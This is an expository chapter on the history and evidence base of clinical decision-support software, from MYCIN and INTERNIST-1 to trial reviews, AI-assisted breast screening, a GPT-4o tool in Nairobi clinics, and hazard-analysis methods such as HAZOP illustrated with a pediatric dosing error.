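An earlier evaluation on blood infections had been encouraging but hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) removed that problem. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each patient up to the start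 of treatment and ran MYCIN on it. They gave the same summaries to five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a senior research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student, who could use textbooks and had no time limit. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions, alongside MYCIN's and those of the eight participants.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. These are some of the results, counting the first two ratings as acceptable:

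| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

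MYCIN came first, but by only two ratings out of 80. The ten prescribers differed significantly as a group, though the student's low score may explain much of that. MYCIN seems to have prescribed about as well as the specialists. Experts disagreed about these patients, and the Stanford specialists averaged only 55.5%, so MYCIN's 65% does not mean that a third of its advice was wrong. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to satisfy most of the judges, it had chosen penicillin alone, and at least half of the judges wanted two drugs.

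MYCIN also recommended drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Ten cases are too few to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. A program that missed a treatable organism in one case out of ten would have a 35% chance of getting through ten cases without a miss. Yu and colleagues say that further tests on several hundred cases confirmed the program's competence.

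More importantly, the study did not involve treating patients. Someone else had already examined the patients and assembled the facts, so the study could not show what would happen if a tired doctor typed in a wrong result or misunderstood a question. It also could not show whether doctors would follow the advice, or notice when it was bad. Like the first Leeds trial, it measured capability, and the paper described the effect on patient care as an open question.

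### Why the developers stopped

The developers say that MYCIN was fully operational and that a clinical test would have taken relatively little extra effort. They did not run one because they expected doctors to reject the program for practical reasons.

The first reason MYCIN never entered routine use was that doctors did not think they needed it. Prescribing data suggested that many did need it, but most seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics.

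MYCIN also fitted badly into a doctor's working day. The doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, often by copying in laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine called SUMEX, and when that was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The team considered linking SUMEX to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources, and thought a research machine could not give doctors reliable service anyway.

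There were also practical reasons MYCIN never entered routine use. Two of the infectious disease experts, Stanton Axline and Yu, were leaving Stanford. Money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the computer scientists had become more interested in building something new.

The developers' list does not include safety, though they had given it some thought. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that routine use would require further evaluation of MYCIN's reliability and effectiveness, and Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the unanswered questions. One reason on the list, that MYCIN needed more knowledge of other infections, also bears on safety, because a program can give bad advice about a disease it does not cover, as the Leeds system did in Copenhagen. But the developers present this as unfinished work rather than a hazard, and their account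 gives no sign that they held MYCIN back for fear of harming patients.

Yu and colleagues had listed MYCIN's up-to-date knowledge among its strengths, but active development ended in late 1978. Over the next five years, a new group of antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not include them. If a hospital had been using the program, its advice would have become outdated without any fault in the software. The developers concluded that an expert system in routine use needs a way to maintain its knowledge.

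### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek oracle"

Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed the more ambitious INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh to diagnose more than 600 diseases across internal medicine. According to Hasman's *My Journey Through the Field of Medical Informatics*, it ranked diseases by points. A disease gained points for each of the patient's findings that suggested it. It lost points for findings that patients with the disease usually have but this patient lacked, and for important findings that it could not explain.

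When one disease ranked clearly above the rest, the program accepted it, removed the findings it explained, and ranked the remaining diseases again. It could therefore diagnose several diseases in one patient, whereas the Leeds program divided a total probability of 100% among seven alternatives.

The developers tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which contained 43 diagnoses. It ranked 25 of them first, though it could not settle on a definite answer for eight of those. The clinicians in the comparison got 28 right. Such cases are very difficult, but they come with unusually complete information. Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he had used similar published cases to teach Pople how doctors diagnose, because they had ample data and known answers.

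The test exposed basic gaps in INTERNIST-1, which did not adequately represent how severe a disease or finding was, could not fully follow the course of an illness, and could not reason about anatomy. Severity matters for safety because a doctor may need to rule out a deadly disease before a more probable minor one.

The team also came to think that it had given doctors the wrong role, because they typed in the findings and waited for a verdict, as if consulting a Greek oracle. In the 1980s the team turned the knowledge base into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a tool that doctors could search and explore for themselves.

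*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* tested QMR, DXplain and two other programs on 105 difficult cases from real patients. Across the four programs, the proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and the average proportion of relevant diagnoses ranged from 19% to 37%. A doctor can use a program's suggestions for ideas if she is able to discard most of them, but they would be a poor substitute for her own judgement.

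### From consultation to interruption

The Stanford group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors give chemotherapy according to detailed research protocols. It entered limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. This time the developers first studied how the clinic worked. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, so the program put the same form on a screen and worked out a treatment plan while they typed. Using it took five to seven minutes. After some doctors asked for printed notes, the program produced those too.

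Under the new arrangement, doctors complained that ONCOCIN interrupted them whenever it needed an extra fact. It also required a reason for tiny changes in dose, even when the doctor had only chosen a more convenient pill size. The developers moved the extra questions further down the form, made them optional, and set a range within which dose changes needed no explanation. These changes were reasonable, but they meant doctors could leave out important facts. The program still required white cell and platelet counts, which show whether a patient can tolerate more chemotherapy.

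Other hospitals built advice into the patient record itself. The best-known early example was HELP, at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. It held patient data and medical rules, so a new laboratory result or prescription could trigger a rule without anyone starting a consultation, as in the digoxin example. The computer did not have to work out a whole diagnosis to produce such alerts, drug checks and reminders, and it already had most of the data.

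MYCIN was useful only to doctors who had already wondered which antibiotic to use. Drug checks could also help doctors who did not know they needed help, by warning them about interactions they had never heard of. But because doctors had not asked for these warnings, they might be in the middle of something else when one appeared, and they had no chance to describe the patient first.

GRIF, a later Dutch system, checked family doctors' requests for laboratory tests against guidelines and displayed a reminder when a request did not fit. Its designers had to leave out guidelines with vague conditions such as "the elderly" or "atypical complaints", but the rest yielded 149 reminders. In a test on 1,217 past requests, GRIF responded wrongly to 13%, judged by the majority view of three expert physicians. In another test, 24 family doctors reviewed their own old request forms and accepted half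 of its reminders. Such systems can also warn a doctor who has departed from the wording of a guideline but followed its purpose. These warnings can annoy the doctor, as Hasman points out, and they add to alert fatigue.

A doctor who had not consulted MYCIN knew that she had received no advice, whereas a request that went through GRIF without a reminder looked as if it had passed a check. Yet 4.5% of the accepted requests turned out to be inappropriate, even though the program and most of the experts had approved them.

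## How good is the evidence that decision support benefits patients?

Researchers have tested decision support in far more trials than most other kinds of software. In *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005) reviewed 100 trials that ran between 1973 and 2004 and involved more than 92,000 patients. Each trial had a control group that received care without the software over the same period, and 88 trials assigned the groups at random. These control groups avoid the main weakness of the before-and-after comparisons in the Leeds studies.

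Clinicians' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64%), but patient outcomes improved in only 7 of the 52 trials that measured them (13%).

| Type of system | Trials where clinicians' performance improved | Trials where patient outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders for preventive care | 16 of 21 | 0 of 1 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 19 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| Disease management | 23 of 37 | 5 of 27 |
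| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

Garg and colleagues counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved by a statistically significant amount. This blunt rule excludes from the seven a trial of software for dosing aminoglycosides, a group of antibiotics. The average hospital stay in that trial fell from 20 days to 16, but most of its other patient outcomes did not improve. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all seven. If none of the systems had any effect and each trial had measured a single outcome, about one of the 52 would have shown a significant improvement by chance.

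Some of the seven improvements were large. In a nursing home trial, 23% of residents were incontinent when nurses had the software's advice, compared with 69% under routine care. An asthma program cut the proportion of patients who reported an attack from 17% to 8%. But no trial found a reduction in deaths.

Most of the trials were too small to detect a reduction in deaths. If 5% of patients would normally die and the software cut this to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group, or 13,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median trial had 488 patients in total, and the largest had 12,989, which is slightly too few.

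Small trials are just as poor at detecting rare harm. If a system seriously injured one patient in 1,000, a trial with 244 patients in the software group would have a 78% chance of recording no such injuries. Garg and colleagues report that systems rarely worsened the measured outcomes, but they sorted trials only by whether the system had succeeded. Their review provides good evidence that decision support often changes what clinicians do, but little evidence of how often the software causes serious harm.

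### When developers test their own systems

In most of the trials, researchers tested software they had built themselves. Clinical performance improved in 51 of these 69 trials (74%), compared with 5 of the 18 (28%) run by independent researchers. The gap remained after Garg and colleagues adjusted for trial quality, but its size is very uncertain because only 18 trials were independent.

Garg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Developers may motivate the staff with their enthusiasm, build software that suits the hospital better, and offer more technical help. They may also judge the results too generously or publish only their successes. The first three reasons would mean that the benefits were real but may not occur in hospitals where the developers don't work, while the last two would mean that some of the reported benefits never existed.

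A hospital that buys a system may not get the published results. In about a fifth of the trials, research funds paid for staff to enter data or deliver the advice. The Leeds project depended on similar help, and few hospitals would pay for such help after a trial ended.

### Six more patients in every hundred

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, measured how much decision support improved care, rather than counting how many trials succeeded. They pooled 122 trials covering about 1.2 million patients. All the trials tested systems that showed advice on screen within the clinical software doctors already used. They excluded specialised diagnostic systems, such as those for medical imaging.

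On average, decision support raised the proportion of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received this care, so an increase of this size would bring the figure to about 45%.

Thirty of the trials reported patient outcomes as percentages, such as the share of patients who reached a target blood pressure or had a bleed. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In an accompanying editorial, Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing and urged a change of direction.

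Simple arithmetic gives an improvement of roughly that size. Suppose a recommended treatment gives one patient in twenty a better outcome. If 5.8 more patients in every hundred receive it, about 0.3 more in every hundred will benefit. The software could therefore work well and still have almost no visible effect on patients. A small gain is worth having across a whole population, as with vaccination. It is harder to justify an alert that interrupts doctors all day to promote care only weakly linked to patients' health.

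Results also varied widely around the average. A quarter of the trials reported improvements of 10 percentage points or more, and one reported an improvement of 62 points. Systems did better when they made doctors give a reason for ignoring the advice, or let them carry out the recommended action from within the alert. They also did much better in children's care. But these differences explained little of the variation, and Kwan and colleagues conclude that achieving worthwhile improvement is still largely a matter of trial and error.

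Unlike Garg and colleagues, they found no advantage for mature systems that hospitals had developed themselves. Smaller trials did report improvements 3.7 points greater than larger trials did. This would be expected if small trials with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, but organisers may also have given small trials more attention.

Sometimes a system fails because it addresses the wrong problem. In *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, Wyatt (1999) recalls testing ACORN, an expert system that advised emergency staff on patients with chest pain. It hardly improved the patients' care because the delays came mostly from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit. Kwan and colleagues give the example of an alert that reminds doctors when to use a broad-spectrum antibiotic. A doctor treating a very sick patient worries mainly that the patient will get worse, and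 a reminder about antibiotic overuse does not address that worry.

Clinicians may also not use the software. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies published since 2000. The review, as quoted by Healthcare Economist, found that overall uptake was 34.2% and that only 12.4% of otherwise suitable studies had reported uptake. If a failed trial doesn't report uptake, readers cannot tell whether the advice was bad or clinicians didn't look at it.

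### Does success fall as the task gets harder?

John Fox, who had complained in 2002 that developers neglected safety, was a developer himself. Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010), in *Delivering clinical decision support services*, sorted 94 of the systems in Garg's review by what the software did:

| What the software did | Systems | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, alerts and reminders | 41 | 30 (73%) |
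| Modelling and prediction | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| Finding relevant information | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Framing and making decisions | 7 | 2 (29%) |

"Framing and making decisions" means working out the options, weighing the evidence for each and recommending one. None of the systems supported care that involves several teams over a long period.

Fox and colleagues describe the successes as significant clinical benefits. However, the successes total 62, the number of trials in which Garg and colleagues found that clinicians performed better. The table therefore almost certainly shows that 30 alert systems changed what clinicians did, but it doesn't show whether their patients were healthier.

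The decline is also less certain than it looks. The last group has only seven systems, and two more successes would have raised its success rate to 57%, slightly above that of the group before it. Fox and colleagues also chose the categories after the results were known. Still, the pattern fits Garg's own finding that diagnostic systems did worst. It also fits an earlier review that Wyatt cites, in which only one of five trials of diagnostic systems showed an improvement.

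Fox took the optimistic view that developers were still learning and had naturally succeeded with simple systems first. Wyatt thought diagnosis was often the wrong target. In one study of doctors searching the medical literature, 41% of queries were about choosing a treatment and only 6% were about diagnosis. Sutton and colleagues blame missing data and the need to type in information, which had also put doctors off MYCIN.

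Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure success. A reminder about a flu vaccination succeeds if more patients get vaccinated, which is easy to influence and count. A program that helps with a difficult diagnosis improves the result only if the doctor would otherwise have been wrong and the program leads her to the right answer. If doctors are rarely wrong in this way, the benefit of even an excellent program will be hard to detect.

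### Eight successes out of eight

Fox's own systems seemed to be an exception. His group at Cancer Research UK developed PROforma, a computer language for describing clinical decisions and their order. Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006) report in *PROforma guidelines and care pathways* that eight trials of PROforma applications had produced quantitative results and that all eight were positive. They describe seven tools, so one tool may have been tested in two trials.

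| Tool | Task | Test | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPSULE | Prescribing in general practice | Doctors' choice of drugs | Accuracy better by about 30% |
| LISA | Adjusting drug doses for children with leukaemia | Past cases | Departures from protocol fell from 37% to zero |
| RAGs | Assessing inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer | Simulated cases | More accurate family trees and risk assessments |
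| REACT | Planning care for people at genetic risk | Scenario with an actor | 7 of 8 geneticists strongly supportive |
| CADMIUM | Interpreting mammograms | Radiographers with and without the tool | More correct classifications, fewer missed cancers |
| TADS | Assessing suspected breast cancer | Paper cases | Potentially critical errors fell from 16 to 1 |
| Retrogram | Choosing HIV drugs | Multicentre trial with patients | More patients reached the target viral load |

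LISA and TADS show how impressive such results can be. LISA gave dose advice for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, where doctors have to adjust the drugs repeatedly according to a detailed protocol. Doctors departed from the protocol on 37% of occasions without LISA and never with it. Of the 36 clinicians who took part, 35 said they would use it if it were routinely available.

TADS was for clinics that examine, scan and, if necessary, biopsy a woman with breast symptoms on the same day. Twenty-four breast specialists worked through paper cases, some with the software and some without. They made 16 potentially critical errors without it and one with it.

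These are good reasons to run a trial with patients, and Fox and colleagues themselves call the LISA result "indicative rather than definitive". Like MYCIN's evaluation, the LISA and TADS tests did not involve treating patients. Agreement with a protocol is also a process measure, and it is a sign of good care only if the protocol is right for the patient.

The HIV trial was the only one of the seven with a reported result in patients under treatment. Retrogram interpreted genetic tests of the virus and advised doctors on which drugs to use. Fox and colleagues report that the genetic test alone improved doctors' decisions, as measured by the amount of virus in patients' blood (viral load), and that many more patients reached the target level when doctors also had Retrogram. They give no figures for either effect. Viral load is much closer to a patient's health than agreement with a guideline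 is, though it is not the same as survival.

Fox and colleagues argued that eight positive results were unlikely to be luck. If each trial were equally likely to come out for or against the software, the chance of eight successes would be 0.5⁸, or 0.0039. Useless software would be even less likely to produce eight statistically significant positive results by chance alone, because its chance of producing one in each trial would be much less than 50%.

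Selective publication is a more worrying explanation than chance. Suppose the systems were useless and each of 16 trials had a 50% chance of a favourable result. About eight would be favourable, and if researchers published only those, readers would see eight successes out of eight. The figure of 0.004 is valid only if the eight trials are all that took place, or if publication did not depend on the results. Nothing suggests that Fox's group hid failures, but the calculation cannot rule it out.

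A better comparison is with other trials run by developers, 74% of which succeeded in Garg's review. At that rate, a group with average systems would have about a one in eleven chance of eight successes in a row (0.74⁸ ≈ 0.09). This comparison still favours PROforma, because Garg's trials took place in patient care and most of the PROforma tests did not. PROforma may be unusually good, but capable developers testing their own tools on paper might also produce this record.

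### Sixty-five decisions

Fox's argument that breast cancer care *needs* decision support is stronger. His group counted about 65 points between a woman's first appointment and the end of her follow-up at which a wrong decision could seriously affect her treatment or safety. If clinicians get each decision right 99% of the time, the chance that all 65 are right is:

0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52

Only about half of the women would receive care without an error. If clinicians are right 95% of the time, the chance of error-free care is 0.95⁶⁵, or just under 0.04, so about 96 women in 100 would experience at least one error.

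Like the Leeds program, the calculation assumes independence, in this case between errors. Real errors probably cluster. A woman with an unusual tumour or missing notes may suffer several, while most others suffer none. At the extreme, the same 1% of women would suffer all the errors and the other 99% would receive error-free care. The average would still be 0.65 errors per woman, so clustering mainly changes who is harmed.

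It also assumes that every woman reaches all 65 decisions, although many women with breast symptoms do not have cancer and leave after the first few. And many wrong decisions do no harm, because a colleague corrects them or the option chosen was nearly as good as the right one.

With these assumptions, software that halved the error rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise the proportion of women with error-free care from 52% to 72%. However, errors caused by the software would accumulate in the same way. If it gave bad advice that nobody caught in one decision out of 200, about 28% of women would be affected. A system that supports a whole course of treatment can do much more good than a single alert, but its own error rate has to be very low.

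### Breast screening in Sweden

Evidence for learned models is strongest in image-based tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the best evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because randomised trials have tested AI in both.

In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also use the software's findings as they read. The trial therefore tested the combined effect of decision support and fewer human readers.

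An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI-supported group for more tests, and 2.0% in the standard group. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Later results were better still. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports cancer detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with decision support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. It also reports 44% less reading work for radiologists and no significant rise in false positives.

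Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some small cancers would never have caused trouble. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers reflect a real benefit, since most were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. These features are encouraging, but they cannot show how a cancer would have progressed if nobody had found it.

Interval cancers, which come to light after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, are a better test because they include cancers that the radiologists missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity, the proportion of cancers that screening detected, rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points, while specificity stayed at 98.5%.

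The published figures imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard reading. A 12% fall would mean about 0.2 fewer per 1,000, whereas screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group. Most of these extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Earlier treatment may well help many of these women, but it would take many more years to show that fewer of them die of breast cancer.

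MASAI is still much stronger evidence than most earlier trials provided. It was a large trial in routine screening, and its investigators checked for the most obvious harm of using fewer readers, missed cancers, and found no sign of it.

The result applies to the trial's software and reading rules. In Norwegian data, version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rules, the other 12.9% would have had only one human reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. This looks like an improvement, but it also means a hospital may be using software that behaves differently from the trial's version.

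### A language model in Nairobi

Most early studies of language models as aids to clinicians used written cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a model in ordinary care at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

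The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background. When a clinician finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, it sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The model returns a colour and an explanation. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red produces a warning that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she still makes the decision.

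The researchers assigned each clinician to work with or without AI Consult and compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Independent physicians reviewed visit records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The study's results imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

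The physicians judged the care from the written notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who had always asked about fever but never recorded it would seem to improve once the tool reminded her to write it down. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better record-keeping would have the most effect. Better record-keeping seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the clinicians with the tool also chose fewer inappropriate drugs.

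Patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so this does not show that the tool was useless. But as in Garg's review, there was good evidence that clinicians performed better and little evidence that patients' health improved.

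The developers were also closely involved, as all but one of the paper's 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent physicians rated the visits, which reduces the risk of bias. When the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits instead, the measured fall in treatment errors was larger, at 22%.

Korom and colleagues looked for harm and found no case in the clinics' safety reports in which the tool's advice had actively caused it. But such reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and connecting it with the software, which is difficult when the tool showed a green tick instead of a red warning.

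Penda had also audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of the tool, which clinicians had to switch on themselves. Its reviewers could assess 99 of them and judged none of the advice unsafe. This suggests that unsafe advice was uncommon, but the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at that rate, a tool that checked every visit could give clinicians unsafe advice for about 30 patients a day.

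## How is active safety management of a decision-support system done?

Most trials of decision support are too small to reveal rare injuries, so developers who want to prevent such injuries have to look for the causes before patients are exposed to them. John Fox's group at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, now part of Cancer Research UK, began working on this in the early 1990s. Its RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project applied methods from safety-critical engineering to medical expert systems. A 1993 editorial, *Decision-Support Systems as Safety-Critical Components*, called for a "safety culture" in medical computing, and in 2000 Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound*, a book on artificial intelligence in hazardous applications.

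The group wanted the system to give reasons for its advice, so that clinicians and reviewers could check it. It also wanted developers to look for hazards that checking the reasons would miss, such as a wrong number in the patient's record.

### Advice that comes with its reasons

The group's PROforma language breaks a decision into five steps. Suppose a six-year-old girl comes to hospital with signs of a serious infection. The medical details here are simplified.

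1. The program infers a goal, which is to start an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacteria.
2. It generates options that could meet the goal, in this case gentamicin and ceftriaxone.
3. It builds arguments for and against each option. Gentamicin kills many of the likely bacteria but can damage the kidneys and hearing. Ceftriaxone is gentler, but the girl's record mentions a severe reaction to a related drug.
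4. It compares the options.
5. It commits to one, provided that the option meets any safety conditions. In decision support this commitment is a recommendation, and the doctor decides.

Fox and colleagues describe a breast cancer system that displays the possible treatments in order of preference, with the arguments for and against each, and ticks the acceptable ones. A doctor who knows that the girl's "severe reaction" was a mild stomach upset can see which argument fails and what the choice would be without it. The Leeds program did not allow this because it multiplied every finding into one probability. MYCIN could list its rules, but its certainty factors mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of missing it, which PROforma can represent as separate arguments.

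The simplest way to rank the options is to count the arguments on each side. Fox and colleagues say this often works very well in practice. But counting treats all arguments as equal, and one argument about a fatal allergy should outweigh five about convenience. The safety conditions in the last step can rule out the dangerous option, but only if somebody has written a condition for that allergy. Patients also weigh the same argument differently. One woman with cancer may accept a harsh treatment to live longer, and another may refuse it.

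Explicit arguments also help show what information a program lacks. A system for colon cancer meetings at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford looks for arguments that would apply if a missing test result were available, and shows the doctors how the result could affect the decision. This would have helped with the digoxin prescription, where a missing potassium result looked the same as a normal one. But such meetings often cover more than 20 patients in about an hour, or less than three minutes each, which limits how many arguments the doctors can read.

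### Rules about safety itself

Cancer treatment was an early test of the approach because the drugs are so toxic. In *Safety and decision support in oncology* (1994), Hammond, Harris and colleagues analysed the hazards of a prototype system for cancer specialists. They worked with oncologists, pharmacists and specialists in medical computing, and combined informal analysis with formal logic.

Fox and colleagues explain what the formal part looked like. Peter Hammond reviewed more than 50 cancer treatment protocols, looking for places where one treatment could make another more dangerous or less effective. He then wrote general rules for managing these interactions. Here is one of them in plain English:

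If a plan contains actions 1 and 2, and doing action 1 first causes a hazardous effect, action 1 should be done after action 2.

For example, the cancer drug cisplatin can damage the kidneys, which clear another cancer drug, methotrexate, from the body. Giving cisplatin first can therefore leave too much methotrexate in the blood, so the rule would put methotrexate first. The rule names no drugs, so a program can apply it to a protocol Hammond never saw, as long as the knowledge base records the interaction.

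A safe system would need other rules besides this one, such as one requiring a kidney test before each dose. Chemotherapy usually comes in repeated cycles, so the cisplatin from one cycle still precedes the methotrexate in the next. The rule also does not account for any hazard the reverse order might have.

Writing knowledge in logic lets a computer check it for contradictions and gaps. If one dosing rule covers children under 12 and another covers those over 12, an automatic check can find that a child of exactly 12 has no rule. But it would miss a dose mistyped as 70 mg per kilogram instead of 7, because the rules would still be consistent. Fox and Thomson accept that nobody can prove a medical knowledge base complete or correct, since it can only capture current professional opinion. They therefore add human checks, in which competent reviewers read the contents and run the program on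 standard cases, and users get an easy way to report problems. The aim is quality control at least as good as that of medical journals and textbooks. This is a reasonable standard for the content, but unlike a textbook, whose readers can stop and think, a program may apply the same mistake to hundreds of patients before anyone reads the rule.

### Effort in proportion to risk

Fox and Thomson's 2002 proposal set out a procedure that any developer could follow. Their argument was partly legal. They worked with risk managers at Cancer Research UK and took independent legal advice to study informally who might be liable if a system's bad advice harmed a patient. They knew of no court rulings on the question in the United States, Europe or elsewhere.

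Fox and Thomson concluded that a supplier would almost certainly owe a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harm) to patients and to clinicians who used the system in good faith. This duty would probably extend to companies that sold systems built by others. Many suppliers relied on disclaimers, some of which offered the software "AS IS" with no promise that it was fit for any purpose. Fox and Thomson's legal advice was that disclaimers gave limited protection, even if users had to accept them before using the program. Insurance could cover some costs but not a damaged reputation. They thought a supplier's best defence would be documents showing that it had followed good practice at every stage, but they found no generally accepted standard of good practice for decision support.

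They did not want every developer to use every safety method. The formal methods of aerospace and nuclear power are difficult and expensive, and the cost could discourage companies from making useful products. Each project should therefore begin with a brief HAZOP, which assigns the system to one of four levels:

| Risk level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following the advice could cause significant, avoidable harm | It recommends a drug that is dangerous for this patient |
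| 2 | The advice should cause no harm, but the system could overlook a situation that needs action | It ignores another illness the patient already has |
| 3 | The system creates and overlooks no present hazard, but might fail to anticipate a later problem | It does not tell other staff what a clinician has done |
| 4 | Use or misuse has no identifiable effect on illness or death | A program that formats a clinic's appointment letters |

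The last example is invented. At levels 1 to 3, the developer adds a "safety life cycle" to the usual quality life cycle. The quality work includes a written plan, recorded tests, and approval by an independent person before release. The safety work includes a full HAZOP, a design obligation for each hazard, tests that the design meets these obligations, and a safety case. Under the ALARP principle, the effort at each stage should be proportionate to the risk.

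Fox and Thomson offered the levels only as a basis for discussion, and the levels need refining. They rank giving bad advice above overlooking a danger, but a system that overlooks sepsis can do more harm than one that recommends a slightly unsuitable painkiller. A system's level also depends on a brief analysis by its developer, who saves a lot of money if the system is placed at level 4.

### One wrong weight, from guide word to safety case

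The girl with the infection weighs 20 kg. A nurse weighs her on a scale set to pounds, reads 44, and types it into a field that expects kilograms. If the dose of gentamicin is 7 mg per kilogram, the software calculates 7 × 44 = 308 mg instead of 7 × 20 = 140 mg, and the girl is about to receive 2.2 times the right dose.

The arguments for gentamicin are as good as before, so a doctor who checks them will find nothing wrong. A limit based on adult doses would not help either, because a 70 kg adult would receive 490 mg.

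A HAZOP could find this hazard before the software is in use. The team might include a children's nurse, a pharmacist, a doctor and a programmer. They take each piece of information that passes through the system and apply the **guide words** to it. For the weight that reaches the dose calculator, they might write:

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
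| No | The weight is missing | The child is too ill to stand on the scale | Treatment starts late |
| More | The weight is too high | Someone enters pounds as kilograms | Overdose |
| Less | The weight is too low | The software treats kilograms as pounds and converts them | Underdose, and the infection gets worse |
| Late | The weight is out of date | Nobody has weighed the child for a year | Underdose, because she has grown |
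| Other than | The weight belongs to another child | The nurse has the wrong record open | Overdose or underdose |

The team then considers the **cause** in the "more" row. The nurse on the team may know that the emergency department has an old scale that displays pounds. Replacing it would remove this source of error, but parents might still give a weight in pounds when a child cannot stand on a scale.

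To judge **severity**, the team considers the worst likely outcome. Too much gentamicin can damage the kidneys and cause permanent hearing loss, so the system belongs at risk level 1. The team also needs a rough estimate of likelihood. Suppose the hospital writes 10,000 weight-based prescriptions for children each year, and one in 2,000, or five a year, relies on a weight in pounds. If pharmacists catch four of the five, one child a year receives the overdose.

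The **design obligation** might be that the software must not calculate a dose until someone has confirmed the unit of weight. The programmer could add a choice between kilograms and pounds, but the field has to start blank. If the software selects kilograms automatically, a hurried nurse will accept it without checking. The screen should also show the full calculation, "7 mg/kg × 44 kg = 308 mg", because a doctor with a small child in front of her may notice that 44 kg is too heavy.

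The team uses the ALARP rule to decide how much more to do. Programming a blank unit field takes a few days, so leaving it out would be hard to justify. A second weighing for every prescription would take 333 hours a year at two minutes each, which is probably too much. If only 600 of the prescriptions are for gentamicin and similarly dangerous drugs, reweighing those children would take 20 hours, and the hospital could reasonably decide to do it.

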